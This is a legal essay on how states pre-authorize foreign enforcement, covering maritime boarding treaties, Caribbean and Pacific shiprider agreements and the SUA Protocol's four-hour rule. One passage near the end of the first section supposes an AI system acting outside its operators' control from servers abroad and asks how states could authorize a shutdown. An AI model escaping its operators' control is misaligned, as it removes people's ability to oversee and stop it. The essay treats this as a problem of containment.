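# Advance permission for foreign enforcement at sea and across borders, and its use in AI emergencies

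## Why officers need permission to act abroad, and how a state can give it beforehand

Police officers, coast guards and navies may normally use their powers only in their own country and on their own country's ships. A state can lift this limit through advance authorization, by agreeing before any incident that another state's officers may act on its ships, in its waters or on its soil. The United States has agreements of this kind with Caribbean and Pacific island states. Several treaties offer a version of it for boarding suspect ships. Police in the Schengen area, the European countries that have dropped routine checks at their shared borders, also rely on advance authorization when they chase a suspect into a neighboring country.

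Officers need permission when they can see what they want to stop but have no right to stop it. For example, a coast guard crew may spot a suspected drug boat flying another country's flag, or police may watch a robber's car cross a bridge into the next state. The officers' state can always ask the other state for permission. Permission given during the incident, in answer to a request, is called case-by-case authorization. It takes time because the requesting state (the one whose officers want to act) has to find the right office in a foreign capital, that office has to check whether the ship is on its register, and an official with the power to decide has to be available.

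Permission sometimes comes quickly. In June 2002 France wanted to stop the *Winner*, a ship under the Cambodian flag. Cambodia's note of consent, reproduced in *Authorizations for maritime law enforcement operations* (2017), bears the same date as the French request. But a freighter making 15 knots covers 60 nautical miles in four hours, and a government that would rather not answer can delay its reply. *Challenges to Maritime Interception Operations in the War on Terror* (Hodgkinson, Cook and colleagues, 2007), written by nine US Navy Reserve lawyers, advises obtaining consent from the ship's own state when in doubt. To save time, it also recommends boarding agreements, which are treaties that set out how one state's officers may obtain permission to board the other's ships.

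### Where a state's power to enforce stops

Enforcement jurisdiction is a state's power to act through its officers: to board, search, arrest, seize or shut down. It normally covers only the state's own territory and ships. A state may use it inside another country only if a treaty, custom or that country's consent permits it.

A state's power to make law reaches further than its power to enforce it. A state can make it a crime for anyone, anywhere, to forge its currency, and it can try a forger who later lands at its airport. But it may not send detectives to arrest the forger in the foreign town where he lives. Officers can be right that an offence is under way abroad and that their own courts could try it, and still have no authority to act there.

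At sea, the rules depend largely on where the ship is, and most of them are in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982). The coastal state is sovereign over its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, though foreign ships may pass through it peacefully. The exclusive economic zone lies beyond the territorial sea and extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. There the coastal state controls fishing, drilling and other uses of natural resources but has no general police power. The high seas are the waters outside every state's zones, and no state can claim sovereignty over them.

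On the high seas, a ship is under the jurisdiction of its flag state, the state where it is registered and whose law governs it. Article 92 of the convention makes that jurisdiction exclusive, and article 58 extends the rule to the exclusive economic zone. The coastal state's officers therefore have little more power over a foreign tanker 50 miles offshore than over one in mid-ocean, except in matters such as fisheries and pollution. After a collision on the high seas, for example, only the flag state may order the ship's detention, even for an investigation. Closer to shore, foreign officers need the coastal state's permission. The host state is the state in whose territory or waters foreign officers act.

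### Boarding without asking the flag state

Article 110 of the United Nations convention has a short list of exceptions. A warship, or another clearly marked government ship with the proper authority, may board a foreign merchant ship on reasonable suspicion that the ship

- is engaged in piracy;
- is engaged in the slave trade;
- is making unauthorized radio or television broadcasts (only certain affected states may act on this one);
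- has no nationality; or
- really has the warship's own nationality, whatever flag it shows.

The list does not include drug trafficking, carrying weapons or breaking another state's sanctions. On drugs, article 108 requires states only to cooperate, and boarding agreements fill this gap. The UN Security Council can also authorize boardings, but it must first vote for a resolution.

Even where the list applies, it mostly gives officers the right to check the ship's papers and, if they are still suspicious, to examine the ship further. Piracy is the only case in which the convention lets every state seize the ship, arrest the people on board and try them.

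Boarding a ship may lead to no further action, as two cases from late 2026 show. Both involved the "shadow fleet", tankers that carry Russian oil around Western sanctions, often under doubtful registration. On 1 December a Spanish special operations team boarded the tanker *Soufia 1* to verify its flag, according to the EU naval force's own account, EUNAVFOR's *Flag Verification Boarding Conducted by Operation ATALANTA Forces*. The team confirmed that the ship had no nationality, and the force then let it go, according to gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026). A few weeks earlier, European personnel had boarded the *Midag* in the Mediterranean, established that its flag was false, and allowed it to sail on. The reason may have been partly practical, since the mission had nowhere to take a detained tanker, according to a maritime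 expert cited in The Insider's *EU naval mission targeting Russia's "shadow fleet" has no port* (2026).

The master of the *Soufia 1* had cooperated and permitted the visit. Hodgkinson and colleagues discuss at length whether a master's consent can substitute for the flag state's. The US military's handbook for naval commanders, quoted in *Authorizations for maritime law enforcement operations*, takes the narrow view that the master's consent lets officers board but gives them no law enforcement authority, and that the master can end the visit at will. The master's consent is therefore an unreliable basis for an arrest.

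If a foreign ship breaks a coastal state's laws in that state's waters and flees, the state's ships may also follow it onto the high seas and arrest it there. Reuland, in *The Customary Right of Hot Pursuit Onto the High Seas*, regards this right as firmly established. The chase must begin while the suspect is still in the relevant zone, after a signal to stop that the suspect can see or hear, and it must continue without a break. It must end as soon as the suspect enters the territorial sea of its own state or of a third state. Sharifu and Chando (2021), in *The Doctrine of Hot Pursuit in Tanzania*, quote Captain Pottengal Mukundan's remark that pirates often work along territorial borders for that reason.

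### Four ways to give permission in advance

A state can remove the legal obstacle by consenting in advance. The foreign officers then act lawfully toward that state as long as they stay within the terms of its consent. The consent must come from someone with the authority to give it. The acting state may not presume consent, even if the other state would have agreed if asked. This is a strong reason to put permission in writing before it is urgently needed.

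The law of the sea allows such arrangements, because articles 92 and 110 both make exceptions for powers that states grant by treaty. These arrangements affect only the states that agree to them. The US National Academies' *The International Legal Framework* points out, for example, that the American counterdrug agreements change the general rules only between their parties. An agreement therefore does not cover a smuggler who registers his boat in a country outside it.

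The broadest form is a standing permission, in which the flag state or host state agrees that foreign officers may act whenever certain conditions are met, without a request in each case. For example, article 16 of a 2003 agreement on drug trafficking in the Caribbean authorizes officers of one party to board and search a suspect ship that claims another party's nationality, if they meet it outside anyone's territorial sea. A party can opt out by giving notice that it wants to decide for itself. Standing permission lets officers act quickly, but the flag state may learn of a boarding only after it has happened.

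Under deemed authorization, or permission by silence, the requesting state must still ask, but it may treat silence as consent if the other state does not answer within an agreed time. A flag state can accept a four-hour version of this under the 2005 Protocol to the SUA Convention, a treaty against violent and terrorist acts at sea. A deadline alone is not enough. Because no state may presume consent, the flag state must have agreed beforehand that its silence will count as consent. The 2005 boarding agreement between the United States and Croatia, for example, requires the state receiving a request to answer within four hours, but that duty does not by itself turn silence into consent.

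A host state can also send one of its own officers, called a shiprider at sea, along with the foreign force. For example, a US Coast Guard cutter might carry a fisheries officer from a Pacific island state that has few patrol boats. The cutter provides the crew, fuel and radar, and in that state's waters it acts under the officer's legal authority. The host state keeps its say over each boarding, and the crew doesn't have to wait for a reply from the host government, but this only works if the officer is already on board.

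Finally, a state may let foreign officers act first and report at once. Schengen police pursuing someone they caught committing a serious offence may follow them across the border if there is no time to give notice. The police must contact the host state's authorities by the time they cross. The host state doesn't approve each crossing beforehand, but it can still call off the pursuit.

The EU has been trying to get similar advance permission to board shadow-fleet tankers. In October 2025 a paper from its diplomatic service raised the idea of agreements with flag states on pre-authorized boardings (Insurance Journal, 2025). The next month the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said the aim was "pre-boarding agreements", according to Agence Europe's *EU wants to conclude agreements*. On 4 December 2026, governments meeting in Paris promised more boardings. EU Insider's *Europe Agrees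 to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers* lists 17 states, Ukraine and the EU as signatories, while gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026) gives the number as more than 20 partner nations. They promised to act within existing international law. The pledge may put more patrols at sea, but it creates no new right to board, because only a tanker's flag state can waive its exclusive jurisdiction.

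### What a permission may include

"Permission to act" is too vague to be of much use to an officer. National laws divide it into separate powers. Section 50 of Australia's Maritime Powers Act 2013, for example, lists boarding, searching, seizing things, detaining vessels and arresting people separately. Five powers are enough for comparing international arrangements, and a state can grant any of them while withholding the next.

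- Enter or board: cross the border, or go onto the ship. On a visit to check a flag, the officers may have little more than this and a look at the papers.
- Search: go through cargo, cabins, equipment and records for evidence.
- Detain: hold a ship, its cargo or the people found there, whether for an hour until the host state's police arrive or for the length of a voyage to port.
- Use force: overcome resistance. In the *Saiga* case of 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated force against a fleeing ship as a last resort, after other measures have failed and the pursuers have given a warning.
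- Prosecute: bring the suspects before the acting state's own courts. This takes a suitable offence in that state's law as well as jurisdiction. Some navies off Somalia caught pirates and then had to release them or hand them to another country, because their own piracy laws were missing or incomplete.

Cambodia's note on the *Winner* shows how much the wording of a permission can matter. It authorized France to "intercept, inspect and take legal action against the ship". This covers boarding, search and some form of proceedings, but does not mention the crew. The French navy confined the crew on board during the voyage to France, and their complaint reached the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights.

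States developed all of these arrangements to deal with ships and fugitives. An AI emergency is a situation in which an AI system acts, or is about to act, outside its operators' control and runs at least partly on machines in another country. Officials who want to stop the system may know which building the machines are in but have no authority to enter it or switch anything off. Could the state where the machines are located give that authority beforehand in any of these four forms, and which of the five powers would it have to hand over?

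## Shiprider agreements: acting with, or on behalf of, the host state's officers

The United States first obtained permissions of this kind to catch drug smugglers in the Caribbean, and later to catch illegal fishing boats in the Pacific. People often call all of these treaties shiprider agreements, though some have no shiprider clause. According to *Bilateral Maritime Law Enforcement Agreements* (2025), a legal note from the US military's Indo-Pacific Command (USINDOPACOM), the Coast Guard has negotiated them since the 1980s, and over 60 nations now have one in some form.

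Other counts are lower. The US Coast Guard gives a figure of "40+" on its website. Robinson (2009), in *You Want Authority With That?*, counted more than 30 agreements against drug smuggling, two-thirds of them with shiprider clauses, and wrote that negotiations for these agreements began in the early 1990s. The figure of 60 also includes agreements on migrants, fishing and weapons shipments, which probably explains much of the difference.

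Smugglers in the Caribbean use speedboats called go-fast boats. Robinson, a Coast Guard lawyer, writes that even where a treaty provides a quick way to request permission, the smuggler may have beached or sunk his boat before it arrives. A shiprider avoids that delay because, in Robinson's words, law enforcement authority "is portable and travels with the officer".

The islands had their own reasons to want help. Vasciannie (2025), in *Shiprider agreement should safeguard Jamaica's national self-respect*, writes that by the 1990s the islands had become drug transshipment points where gangs fought over turf, and that small, poor states risked "state capture" by the cartels.

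### What the usual clauses permit

Much of the Caribbean signed a text that the US government had drafted. Antigua and Barbuda, Saint Lucia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis signed drug agreements between 13 and 20 April 1995. Antigua and Barbuda's agreement, printed in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (2017), took effect on the day it was signed. Barbados insisted on a different text, the US Department of State's *Shiprider Agreement Between the United States of America and Barbados* (1997), which took effect sixteen months after signature.

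Both treaties cover the same four situations at sea. In the first, a host officer is traveling on the US ship. In the second, the US crew meets a suspect ship flying the host's flag outside any state's territorial sea. In the third, a suspect ship flees into the host's territorial sea with the US ship following it. In the fourth, the suspect ship is already in the host's territorial sea when the US ship finds it.

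| Clause | Antigua and Barbuda (1995) | Barbados (1997) |
|---|---|---|
| Shiprider | The rider may authorize pursuit, entry and drug patrols. The treaty requires no further call. | The rider may authorize pursuit and entry. Barbados must expressly approve the operation first. |
| Boarding a ship of the host's flag, outside any territorial sea | The US crew may board and search on suspicion, without a call. | The US must call to check the ship's registration. After three hours' silence its crew may board, question people and search. |
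| Pursuit into the territorial sea, no rider aboard | The crew may follow, board and search. If it finds evidence, it may hold the ship and then ask for instructions. | The crew may follow and order the ship to stop. It must report, ask for instructions and wait. |
| Entry to investigate, no rider aboard | If no rider is available, the crew may enter, board and search, and hold the ship on evidence. Ships flying Antigua's flag are exempt from this boarding power. | The crew must first check that no Barbadian vessel is immediately available. It may then enter and keep the suspect in sight. |

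The two shiprider clauses are fairly similar, but the treaties differ greatly when the US ship has no rider aboard. Off Antigua, a US crew can search and hold a foreign freighter before anyone in the Antiguan government knows, because the treaty itself gives permission. Off Barbados, the same crew can signal the freighter to stop, but after that it may help only as Barbadian officers direct.

The three-hour rule for Barbadian ships is a form of deemed authorization. The US must first make its request orally, then confirm it in writing, with the ship's name and number if known and the grounds for suspicion. The clause does not mention holding the ship after the search.

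Under the overflight clause in the Barbados agreement, US law enforcement agencies may fly planes in Barbadian airspace without asking each time. They must give the civil aviation authorities reasonable notice of planned flights and follow the authorities' navigation instructions. For an unplanned chase, the two sides exchange whatever safety information they have.

The order-to-land clause lets a US crew order a plane suspected of carrying drugs to land in Barbados, as far as both countries' laws allow. Scheduled airliners and other authorized flights are exempt. The USINDOPACOM note instead describes this clause as a power to direct vessels to port, but a drafter would do better to follow the treaty. The note also lists a seventh usual clause, on moving suspects, ships and evidence across borders for trial.

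### One chase, from sighting to handover

Suppose a patrol plane spots a go-fast boat heading for Barbados, and a US cutter with a Barbadian police officer aboard is nearby. The plane is probably flying for Joint Interagency Task Force South, a US military center that watches the smuggling routes with American, Canadian, Dutch and British ships and aircraft. According to GAO's *Coast Guard* (2026), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, the task force then passes its information, and control of the ships and planes involved, to a law enforcement agency such as the Coast Guard, which makes the interception. The Coast Guard also puts small teams on Navy and allied warships so that someone with the power to board is already there.

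Barbados has already approved the operation. When the boat crosses into Barbadian waters, the police officer authorizes the cutter to follow. The cutter has to fly the Barbadian flag or ensign as well as its own while it works on Barbados's behalf.

Under article 3, Barbadian law applies and the Barbadian authorities control and direct the operation, but the United States keeps operational and tactical control of its own ship. The Barbadian officer therefore decides whether anyone boards the suspect vessel, the American captain decides where the cutter goes and how fast, and either can stop the operation.

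The Barbadian officer must also carry out any boarding, search, seizure or detention himself. US crew members may help only if he expressly asks, only in the way he asks, and only if both countries' laws allow it, though they may always defend themselves. An officer facing four smugglers would need a lot of help, so it makes sense for the team to agree before the voyage on what he'll ask for. The boat and the people on it then go to the Barbadian authorities, and the country that did the boarding must promptly report the results to the other.

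If the Barbadian officer is not aboard when the chase reaches the edge of the territorial sea, the cutter reports, follows the boat, signals it to stop and waits for instructions. Barbados may send its own officers to take over, or direct the cutter to escort the boat to a named place.

A real operation in 2007 followed much the same steps, with a Chinese officer as the shiprider. China and the United States had agreed in 1993 to let each other's officials aboard ships that police driftnet fishing. International law bans driftnets above a certain length on the high seas. On 14 September 2007 the cutter *Boutwell* chased a Chinese fishing boat that tried to foul the propellers of the cutter's small boats. Robinson's article recounts that the Chinese officer and eight Americans boarded the boat and confirmed that it had been fishing illegally with driftnets. The officer took the boat into custody,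 and a Chinese patrol vessel later collected it for prosecution under Chinese law. He seized five more boats over the next three weeks.

His authority came from China as the flag state, because the boats were Chinese and on the high seas. A Barbadian rider in Barbadian waters has the authority of the coastal state, which also covers foreign ships.

### What Jamaica and Barbados refused

The United States wanted a uniform text for the whole Caribbean. Vasciannie writes that most members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) accepted the general US approach without major objections, but that Jamaica and Barbados resisted because they thought some draft provisions damaged their sovereignty. In 1996, Trinidad and Tobago agreed to let US authorities pursue suspects into its waters and airspace. Its prime minister, Basdeo Panday, recalled in an Associated Press report that neighbors then accused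 the country of sacrificing its sovereignty.

Brown (1997) set out the legal objection in *Now That the Ship Has Docked*, published in CARICOM's magazine. She worried about ships from third countries, which had not consented. She also worried about precedent, because what states do repeatedly under treaties can become customary law that binds everyone. If one island after another gave the United States broad powers, those powers might come to look like the normal rule in the Caribbean.

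The US government's legal argument hasn't gone that way. In 2025 the Indo-Pacific Command's lawyers still based every operation on the partner state's consent and claimed no general right to act in its waters. Brown's concern about third countries is harder to dismiss. Under the Antiguan text, a US crew with no local officer aboard may search a third country's ship in Antigua's waters without the flag state's consent.

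Barbados refused to let American crews search ships in its waters on their own initiative, and its treaty states that nothing in it permits random patrols. Jamaica's rules depend on the ship's location and nationality. According to Vasciannie, a Jamaican shiprider may authorize US searches of both Jamaican and foreign ships in Jamaica's internal and archipelagic waters, its territorial sea and the contiguous zone, a belt of water just outside the territorial sea. Farther out, in the exclusive economic zone and on the high seas, he may authorize searches of Jamaican ships but can't authorize searches of foreign ships for drugs.

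If no Jamaican rider is aboard, the Americans must telephone Jamaica's Central Authority for permission. The Central Authority is Jamaica's contact point, the office it has named to receive and answer requests. Jamaica thus kept case-by-case authorization in the same situation where Antigua had given it up.

Both governments also insisted on reciprocity. The Antigua agreement lets US ships enter Antiguan waters and lets US officers ride on Antiguan boats, where they may enforce American law once the boats are outside Antigua's territorial sea. The Barbados agreement gives rights to both countries. A Barbadian patrol vessel may follow a suspect into US waters, including those around Puerto Rico, and Barbadian aircraft may use US airspace.

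Few people expected that to happen, and Brown conceded that Barbados and Jamaica were unlikely to use most of their new rights in American waters and airspace. She still called reciprocity a useful check between sovereign states, but said it becomes more valuable as the weaker state becomes more likely to use it. By that measure, these rights had little day-to-day value. They may have mattered more during the drafting, because the United States could hardly demand powers off Bridgetown that it would not accept for a Barbadian crew off San Juan.

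Unequal resources also affected the bargaining. According to CIMSEC's *Pushing or Overstepping*, many of the states where drugs originate or pass through signed in exchange for economic and military aid. Their consent is legally valid, but a government that needs the patrols and the aid cannot easily reject the draft agreement.

Defenders of the agreements reply that strict borders protect criminals. Robinson describes smugglers who use sovereignty as a shield and points to the minutes lost while a coastal state decides. Defenders also argue that a state uses its sovereignty when it invites help, and that it can withdraw the invitation. Barbados, for example, can end its treaty on three months' notice. *Bilateral Diplomacy*, a journal article on the Jamaican agreement, presents the agreement as a diplomatic success that grew out of a good relationship and the duties both states had accepted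 in the 1988 UN drug convention.

The argument about invited help is strongest when a host officer aboard or a host official reached by phone decides about the particular ship. It is weaker for standing permission, which the host state gave years earlier. Belize seems to have reconsidered giving such permission. It had signed the American text, but the Dutch Treaty Database records that under the later Caribbean regional treaty of 2003, Belize declared that others may board its ships outside territorial waters only with its express written consent.

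Jamaica's agreement was worded more carefully, but problems arose under it too. In October 2020 the US Coast Guard, acting under the agreement, intercepted the *Lady Lawla*, a Jamaican-registered vessel with four Jamaican men aboard. Caribbean Today's *Jamaica and US Agree on Updated Shiprider Agreement* reports that the case led the two governments to work out new operating procedures. These took effect on 16 June 2021, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Jamaica, US implement changes to Shiprider Agreement* (2021). Caribbean National Weekly reported that a Jamaican minister, Senator Johnson Smith, said the United States had apologized for its handling of the case.

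The Jamaican public still hadn't been told what the new rules were when Vasciannie wrote in November 2025. He asked whether the rules changed how much force US crews may use in Jamaican waters or against Jamaican ships. The question had some urgency because the US military was by then attacking suspected drug boats in the region.

### Officers with legal powers in both countries

Canada and the United States tried a different arrangement on their shared waterways, where smugglers could escape either country's police by crossing the border. In August and September 2007, the US Coast Guard and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police ran a pilot program in which every patrol boat carried officers from both countries. The boats patrolled the St. Lawrence around Cornwall, Ontario, and the waters between British Columbia and Washington State.

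Each country also gave the other's officers legal powers of their own, a step known as cross-designation. The Americans became constables under Canadian law, and the Canadians became customs officers under US law. Whichever country the boat was in, that country's officers stayed directly in charge, and their foreign colleagues helped as needed.

Under the Barbados treaty, an American helps to search a boat only at the Barbadian officer's request. A cross-designated American in Canadian waters is himself an officer under Canadian law, though he still works under Canadian direction. Cross-designation makes a joint team easier to use, but the host state has to trust the foreign officers enough to appoint them, and somebody has to train them and do the paperwork. The US immigration and customs agency managed the American side of the appointments.

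In over 1,200 hours of patrols, the pilot's 40 cross-designated officers boarded 187 vessels, made 12 arrests and seized six smuggling boats, more than a million contraband cigarettes and over 200 pounds of marijuana. Robinson also reports that seizures on land rose markedly during the operation, which could mean smugglers were shifting away from the water. Two months is too short to tell whether the effect would have lasted. After the pilot, the two governments reached a preliminary agreement to develop a permanent program.

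### The Pacific agreements and action with no host officer aboard

In the Pacific, shiprider agreements were aimed mainly at illegal fishing. *Bilateral Agreements* (Norris, 2009) lists five permanent agreements that took effect during 2008, with Palau, Micronesia, the Cook Islands, the Marshall Islands and Kiribati. Earlier agreements had each lasted for a single patrol. Palau and the Marshall Islands each had one patrol boat at the time, and Micronesia had three. Pacific patrol boats were often out of service for lack of crew, parts or fuel.

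On 12 February 2008, two US cutters carrying Micronesian officers each boarded a Japanese fishing vessel in Micronesia's exclusive economic zone. Both Japanese vessels had broken Micronesian fishing rules, and the cutters escorted them to Pohnpei. The owners of one settled with Micronesia's government for $25,000.

But getting a shiprider aboard "can be a real logistical challenge", a Coast Guard captain said in *U.S., Federated States of Micronesia Sign Expanded Shiprider Agreement* (Muir, 2022). Micronesia has more than 600 islands, and in 2022 it had two patrol boats for one of the world's largest exclusive economic zones. On 13 October 2022 it signed an expanded agreement with the United States that lets US crews act for Micronesia without a Micronesian officer present.

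A US crew that wants to board a fishing vessel in Micronesia's zone sends a request through its own command center to the Micronesian National Police. The police send their approval back through the same channel, and the crew then boards on Micronesia's behalf. The Embassy of the Federated States of Micronesia calls this "remote coordination of authorities". By January 2023 the cutter *Frederick Hatch* had carried out a boarding this way, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Coast Guard Gets Authority to Enforce Micronesian Fisheries Laws* (2023).

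Each boarding probably needs its own approval. Muir describes a procedure for obtaining Micronesia's approval to act, and Georgetown University's *Shiprider Agreements Making Headway*, written by a former US official who helped negotiate several Pacific agreements, calls it "remote authorization". Neither source mentions or rules out blanket permission for a whole patrol. If each boarding does need its own approval, Micronesia still authorizes boardings case by case, but it settled the procedure and the contact point in advance so that the crew knows whom to call and the police know what the crew is asking for.

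Palau signed a similar agreement in August 2023. Schuler (2023) reported in *U.S. Coast Guard to Enforce Maritime Regulations in Palau Waters* that US crews could enforce Palau's rules "unilaterally", which sounds more like standing permission. A Coast Guard release carried by Seapower (2023) confirms that no Palauan officer need be present and mentions no approval step. President Surangel Whipps wanted help against illegal fishing and "uninvited vessels". In October, before US crews had begun using the new powers, the two sides rehearsed them in a tabletop exercise with Palau's agencies.

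Under an addendum of 5 April 2024, which the US Coast Guard (2024) announced, Samoa may itself ask the Coast Guard to inspect a vessel and enforce Samoan rules with no Samoan officer aboard. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser described this as essentially deputizing US patrols, but Samoa has more control than "deputizing" implies because it still has to make the request.

Papua New Guinea's patrols suggest that it doesn't belong on the same list, although press reports, including one carried by the Pacific news service PINA, often put it there. The treaty, catalogued as the US Department of State's *Maritime matters* (2023), dates from 22 May 2023 and took effect that August. The Coast Guard's account of the first patrol, *Papua New Guinea leads joint maritime operations with U.S. Coast Guard* (2023), describes an agreement that lets local shipriders travel on US ships. Foreign Policy Research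 Institute's *Strengthening Pacific Security* reports at least three joint patrols, each with two local officers who decided which vessels to board and how to handle violations. In practice, then, the two countries have used the treaty as an ordinary shiprider agreement.

### Results, and the position in 2025 and 2026

The first Papua New Guinea patrol spent over ten days at sea in August and September 2023. According to Seapower, it carried out four boardings, made six observation reports and found one violation involving a vessel's tracking system, for which the national fisheries authority fined the operator.

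During a patrol off Vanuatu in February 2024, Vanuatu officers on the cutter *Harriet Lane* inspected a dozen foreign fishing vessels and found violations on half of them. Some had fish in their coolers that their logbooks didn't show, some lacked proper records of crew transfers, and some captains were using other people's licenses. The six vessels were Chinese, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported, and Vanuatu's officials had not been able to inspect Chinese boats at work in their waters for years.

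By late March the *Harriet Lane* had made 28 boardings across several island states. Its commander told BenarNews, in the report carried by PINA, that this was more than a third of what the six smaller cutters in Hawaii and Guam make in a year. Those six therefore make fewer than 84 a year, in an area where Micronesia's zone alone covers more than a million square miles. The US embassy in Samoa credits the expanded agreements with more boardings and greater deterrence. The boarding counts are better evidence of more boardings than of deterrence, since nobody has published figures showing that illegal fishing has fallen as a result.

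The Foreign Policy Research Institute warns that a single patrol a year risks looking like a photo opportunity. It also advises the United States to respect its partners' concerns about sovereignty, while recommending the agreements as a way to keep China out of the region. These two aims can conflict, because an island state may want fewer poachers but not want to take sides between the United States and China.

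As of February 2025, the United States had agreements with 12 Pacific island countries. The Georgetown article describes Solomon Islands as a holdout that has moved closer to China on policing. Chinese officials argue that a coastal state may not transfer its enforcement powers to another country, and they question whether the agreements can apply to Chinese ships. The USINDOPACOM note replies that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives coastal states enforcement rights in their economic zones without prescribing whose ships they must use. That answer is sound where the coastal state directs the work, but the note is also advocacy and includes suggested talking points against China.

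The note goes further and asserts that partner officials take part in every activity. Under the newer agreements, their participation may be limited to a message from a command center. China itself has used the older method, when its fisheries officers sailed on American cutters.

A shiprider's permission is useful only if a ship is there to act on it, and in the Caribbean ships are scarcer than legal permission. The GAO found that the Coast Guard missed its main target for drug interdiction in every fiscal year from 2015 to 2024, partly because of longstanding shortages of people and equipment. The Coast Guard had also moved ships to migrant patrols after 2021. Its officials consider the target a poor measure and have introduced new ones.

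## Asking to board under the 2005 SUA Protocol, and the optional four-hour rule

Shiprider agreements bind two states at a time, and one of them is usually the United States. A crew searching for smuggled weapon parts may find them on a ship flying any flag, and the crew's government will often have no such agreement with the flag state. The 2005 Protocol to the SUA Convention offers one boarding procedure to every state that joins. SUA stands for the suppression of unlawful acts against the safety of maritime navigation. States negotiated the convention and the protocol at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping.

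### What the two treaties punish

The 1988 convention grew out of the hijacking of the Italian cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. On 7 October 1985, four men from the Palestine Liberation Front who had boarded as passengers seized the ship off Egypt and killed an American on board. Beckman (2026), in *International Crimes Conventions and the Safety and Security of Maritime Navigation*, describes the argument that followed over whether this was piracy, since only one ship was involved. The convention avoids that argument by making it an offence to seize a ship by force, or to endanger its safe navigation by attacking people on board or damaging it. A state that finds a suspect on its territory must extradite him or send the case to its own prosecutors.

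However, the convention created no new power to stop a ship at sea. Klein, in *The right of visit and the 2005 Protocol*, identifies this as the gap in the convention, because states could try offenders but had no agreed means of catching them.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the United States led more than three years of talks on a revision. States adopted the Protocol in London on 14 October 2005, and it took effect on 28 July 2010. It adds three main groups of offences:

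- using a ship as a weapon, or using explosives, radioactive material or a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon on or from a ship, in order to terrorize a population or coerce a government;
- carrying such weapons by sea, or the materials, equipment or software for making them, with the knowledge or intent that the Protocol specifies for each;
- carrying a person who has committed an offence under this convention or one of nine other treaties, mostly on terrorism, to help him escape prosecution.

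"Transport" here means arranging or controlling the movement of an item or person. A deckhand therefore commits no offence just by being aboard a ship that carries a sealed container of centrifuge parts.

### From suspicion to the flag state's answer

Article 8bis, which the Protocol adds to the convention, sets out the boarding procedure. The Centre for International Law's *2005 Protocol to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (2005) reproduces the article in full. The procedure applies when officers of one party meet a ship that flies another party's flag or shows its marks of registry. The officers need reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship, or someone on it, has been, is or is about to be involved in one of the offences. The ship must also be outside every state's territorial sea, so the procedure applies in exclusive economic zones as well as on the high seas.

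The officers' state begins by asking the other state to confirm that the ship is on its register. If possible, the request should give the ship's name, its IMO number (a permanent identification number), its port of registry and the ports it is sailing from and to. The officers' state may make the request by telephone but must confirm it in writing as soon as it can. The other state must acknowledge the request immediately and respond "as expeditiously as possible".

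This step exposes false flags. If the supposed flag state replies that it has no record of the ship, the ship may have no nationality, and a warship can then use the ordinary right of visit under the law of the sea, which Article 8bis does not change.

If the flag state confirms the nationality, the requesting state asks for permission to board and take "appropriate measures". These can include stopping the ship, searching it, its cargo and the people aboard, and questioning them. The flag state has four possible answers. It may

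- authorize the boarding, with or without conditions;
- board and search the ship with its own officers;
- board and search together with the requesting state;
- refuse.

The flag state needs no specific reason to refuse. Boarding the ship itself, or jointly with the requesting state, is realistic only if it has officers within reach, and a small country with a large international register rarely does. A flag state that suspects one of its own ships can also ask other parties for help, and they must do their best with the means they have.

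By default, nobody may board a ship without the flag state's express authorization, so the Protocol stays close to the ordinary law of the sea. Joining gives states an agreed form of request and obliges them to answer quickly. Both sides must also consider whether it would be safer to search the ship in the next port than at sea.

Even express permission can have limited legal effect. When Denmark ratified the protocol in 2018, it declared that its authorization means only that it will not plead an infringement of Danish sovereignty, and that Danish authorities cannot authorize another state to take legal action on Denmark's behalf. The declaration appears on the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* page.

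French officers who board a Danish freighter with Denmark's permission must find their power to search and question in French law. Denmark has only promised not to object to the boarding. It hasn't given them its own legal powers, as a state does when it puts a shiprider aboard a foreign cutter. Article 8bis requires every party to give its own officers the necessary powers. If a party hasn't done so, its officers could board the Danish ship without violating Denmark's rights and still have no lawful power over the crew.

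### What the four-hour rule does

The Protocol is commonly said to let any party board if the flag state does not answer within four hours. In one version, from Hamid and Win's *Assessing the Viability of the 2005 Protocol to the Convention* (2012), the requesting state waits four hours and then notifies the IMO's Secretary-General, who grants the authorization. Hamid and Win conclude that the rule conflicts with the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction, that it explains why so few states had joined, and that the parties should delete it.

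Hamid and Win misidentify the state that gives the notification. Under paragraph 5(d) of Article 8bis, a *flag state* may notify the Secretary-General, when it joins or later, that its silence after four hours will count as permission to board its ships. The Secretary-General only receives the notification and has no power to authorize anything. If a flag state has not filed one, its silence never counts as permission, however long it lasts. The change that Hamid and Win want is therefore already available to any government and requires no effort.

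Paragraph 5(e) offers a broader option. A flag state may notify the Secretary-General that other parties have standing permission to board and search its ships on suspicion of one of the offences, with no waiting period. A state can withdraw either notification at any time.

| What the flag state has filed | Effect of its silence | What officers may do without a further answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Nothing under Article 8bis |
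| A 5(d) notification | Permission, four hours after it acknowledges a request to confirm nationality | Board, search and question |
| A 5(e) notification | None, because it has already given permission | Board, search and question |

Paragraph 5(e) does not make clear whether officers must still request confirmation of a ship's nationality. It covers ships that fly the state's flag or show its mark of registry, so officers can apparently rely on what they see. But the duty to request confirmation comes earlier in the same list of steps, and 5(e) does not expressly remove it. A careful commander would send the request anyway and would not need to wait for the reply.

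A party to the SUA Protocol keeps its veto over boardings by default, whereas a party to the 2003 Caribbean drug agreement has to opt out of giving advance permission, as Belize did.

Both notifications give officers limited powers to board the ship, search it, its cargo and the people on it, and ask questions. Under 5(d) they may also look for papers that show the ship's nationality. The ordinary request for permission mentions ordering the ship to stop. Neither notification paragraph does, though the power to board a freighter would be of little use without the power to stop it.

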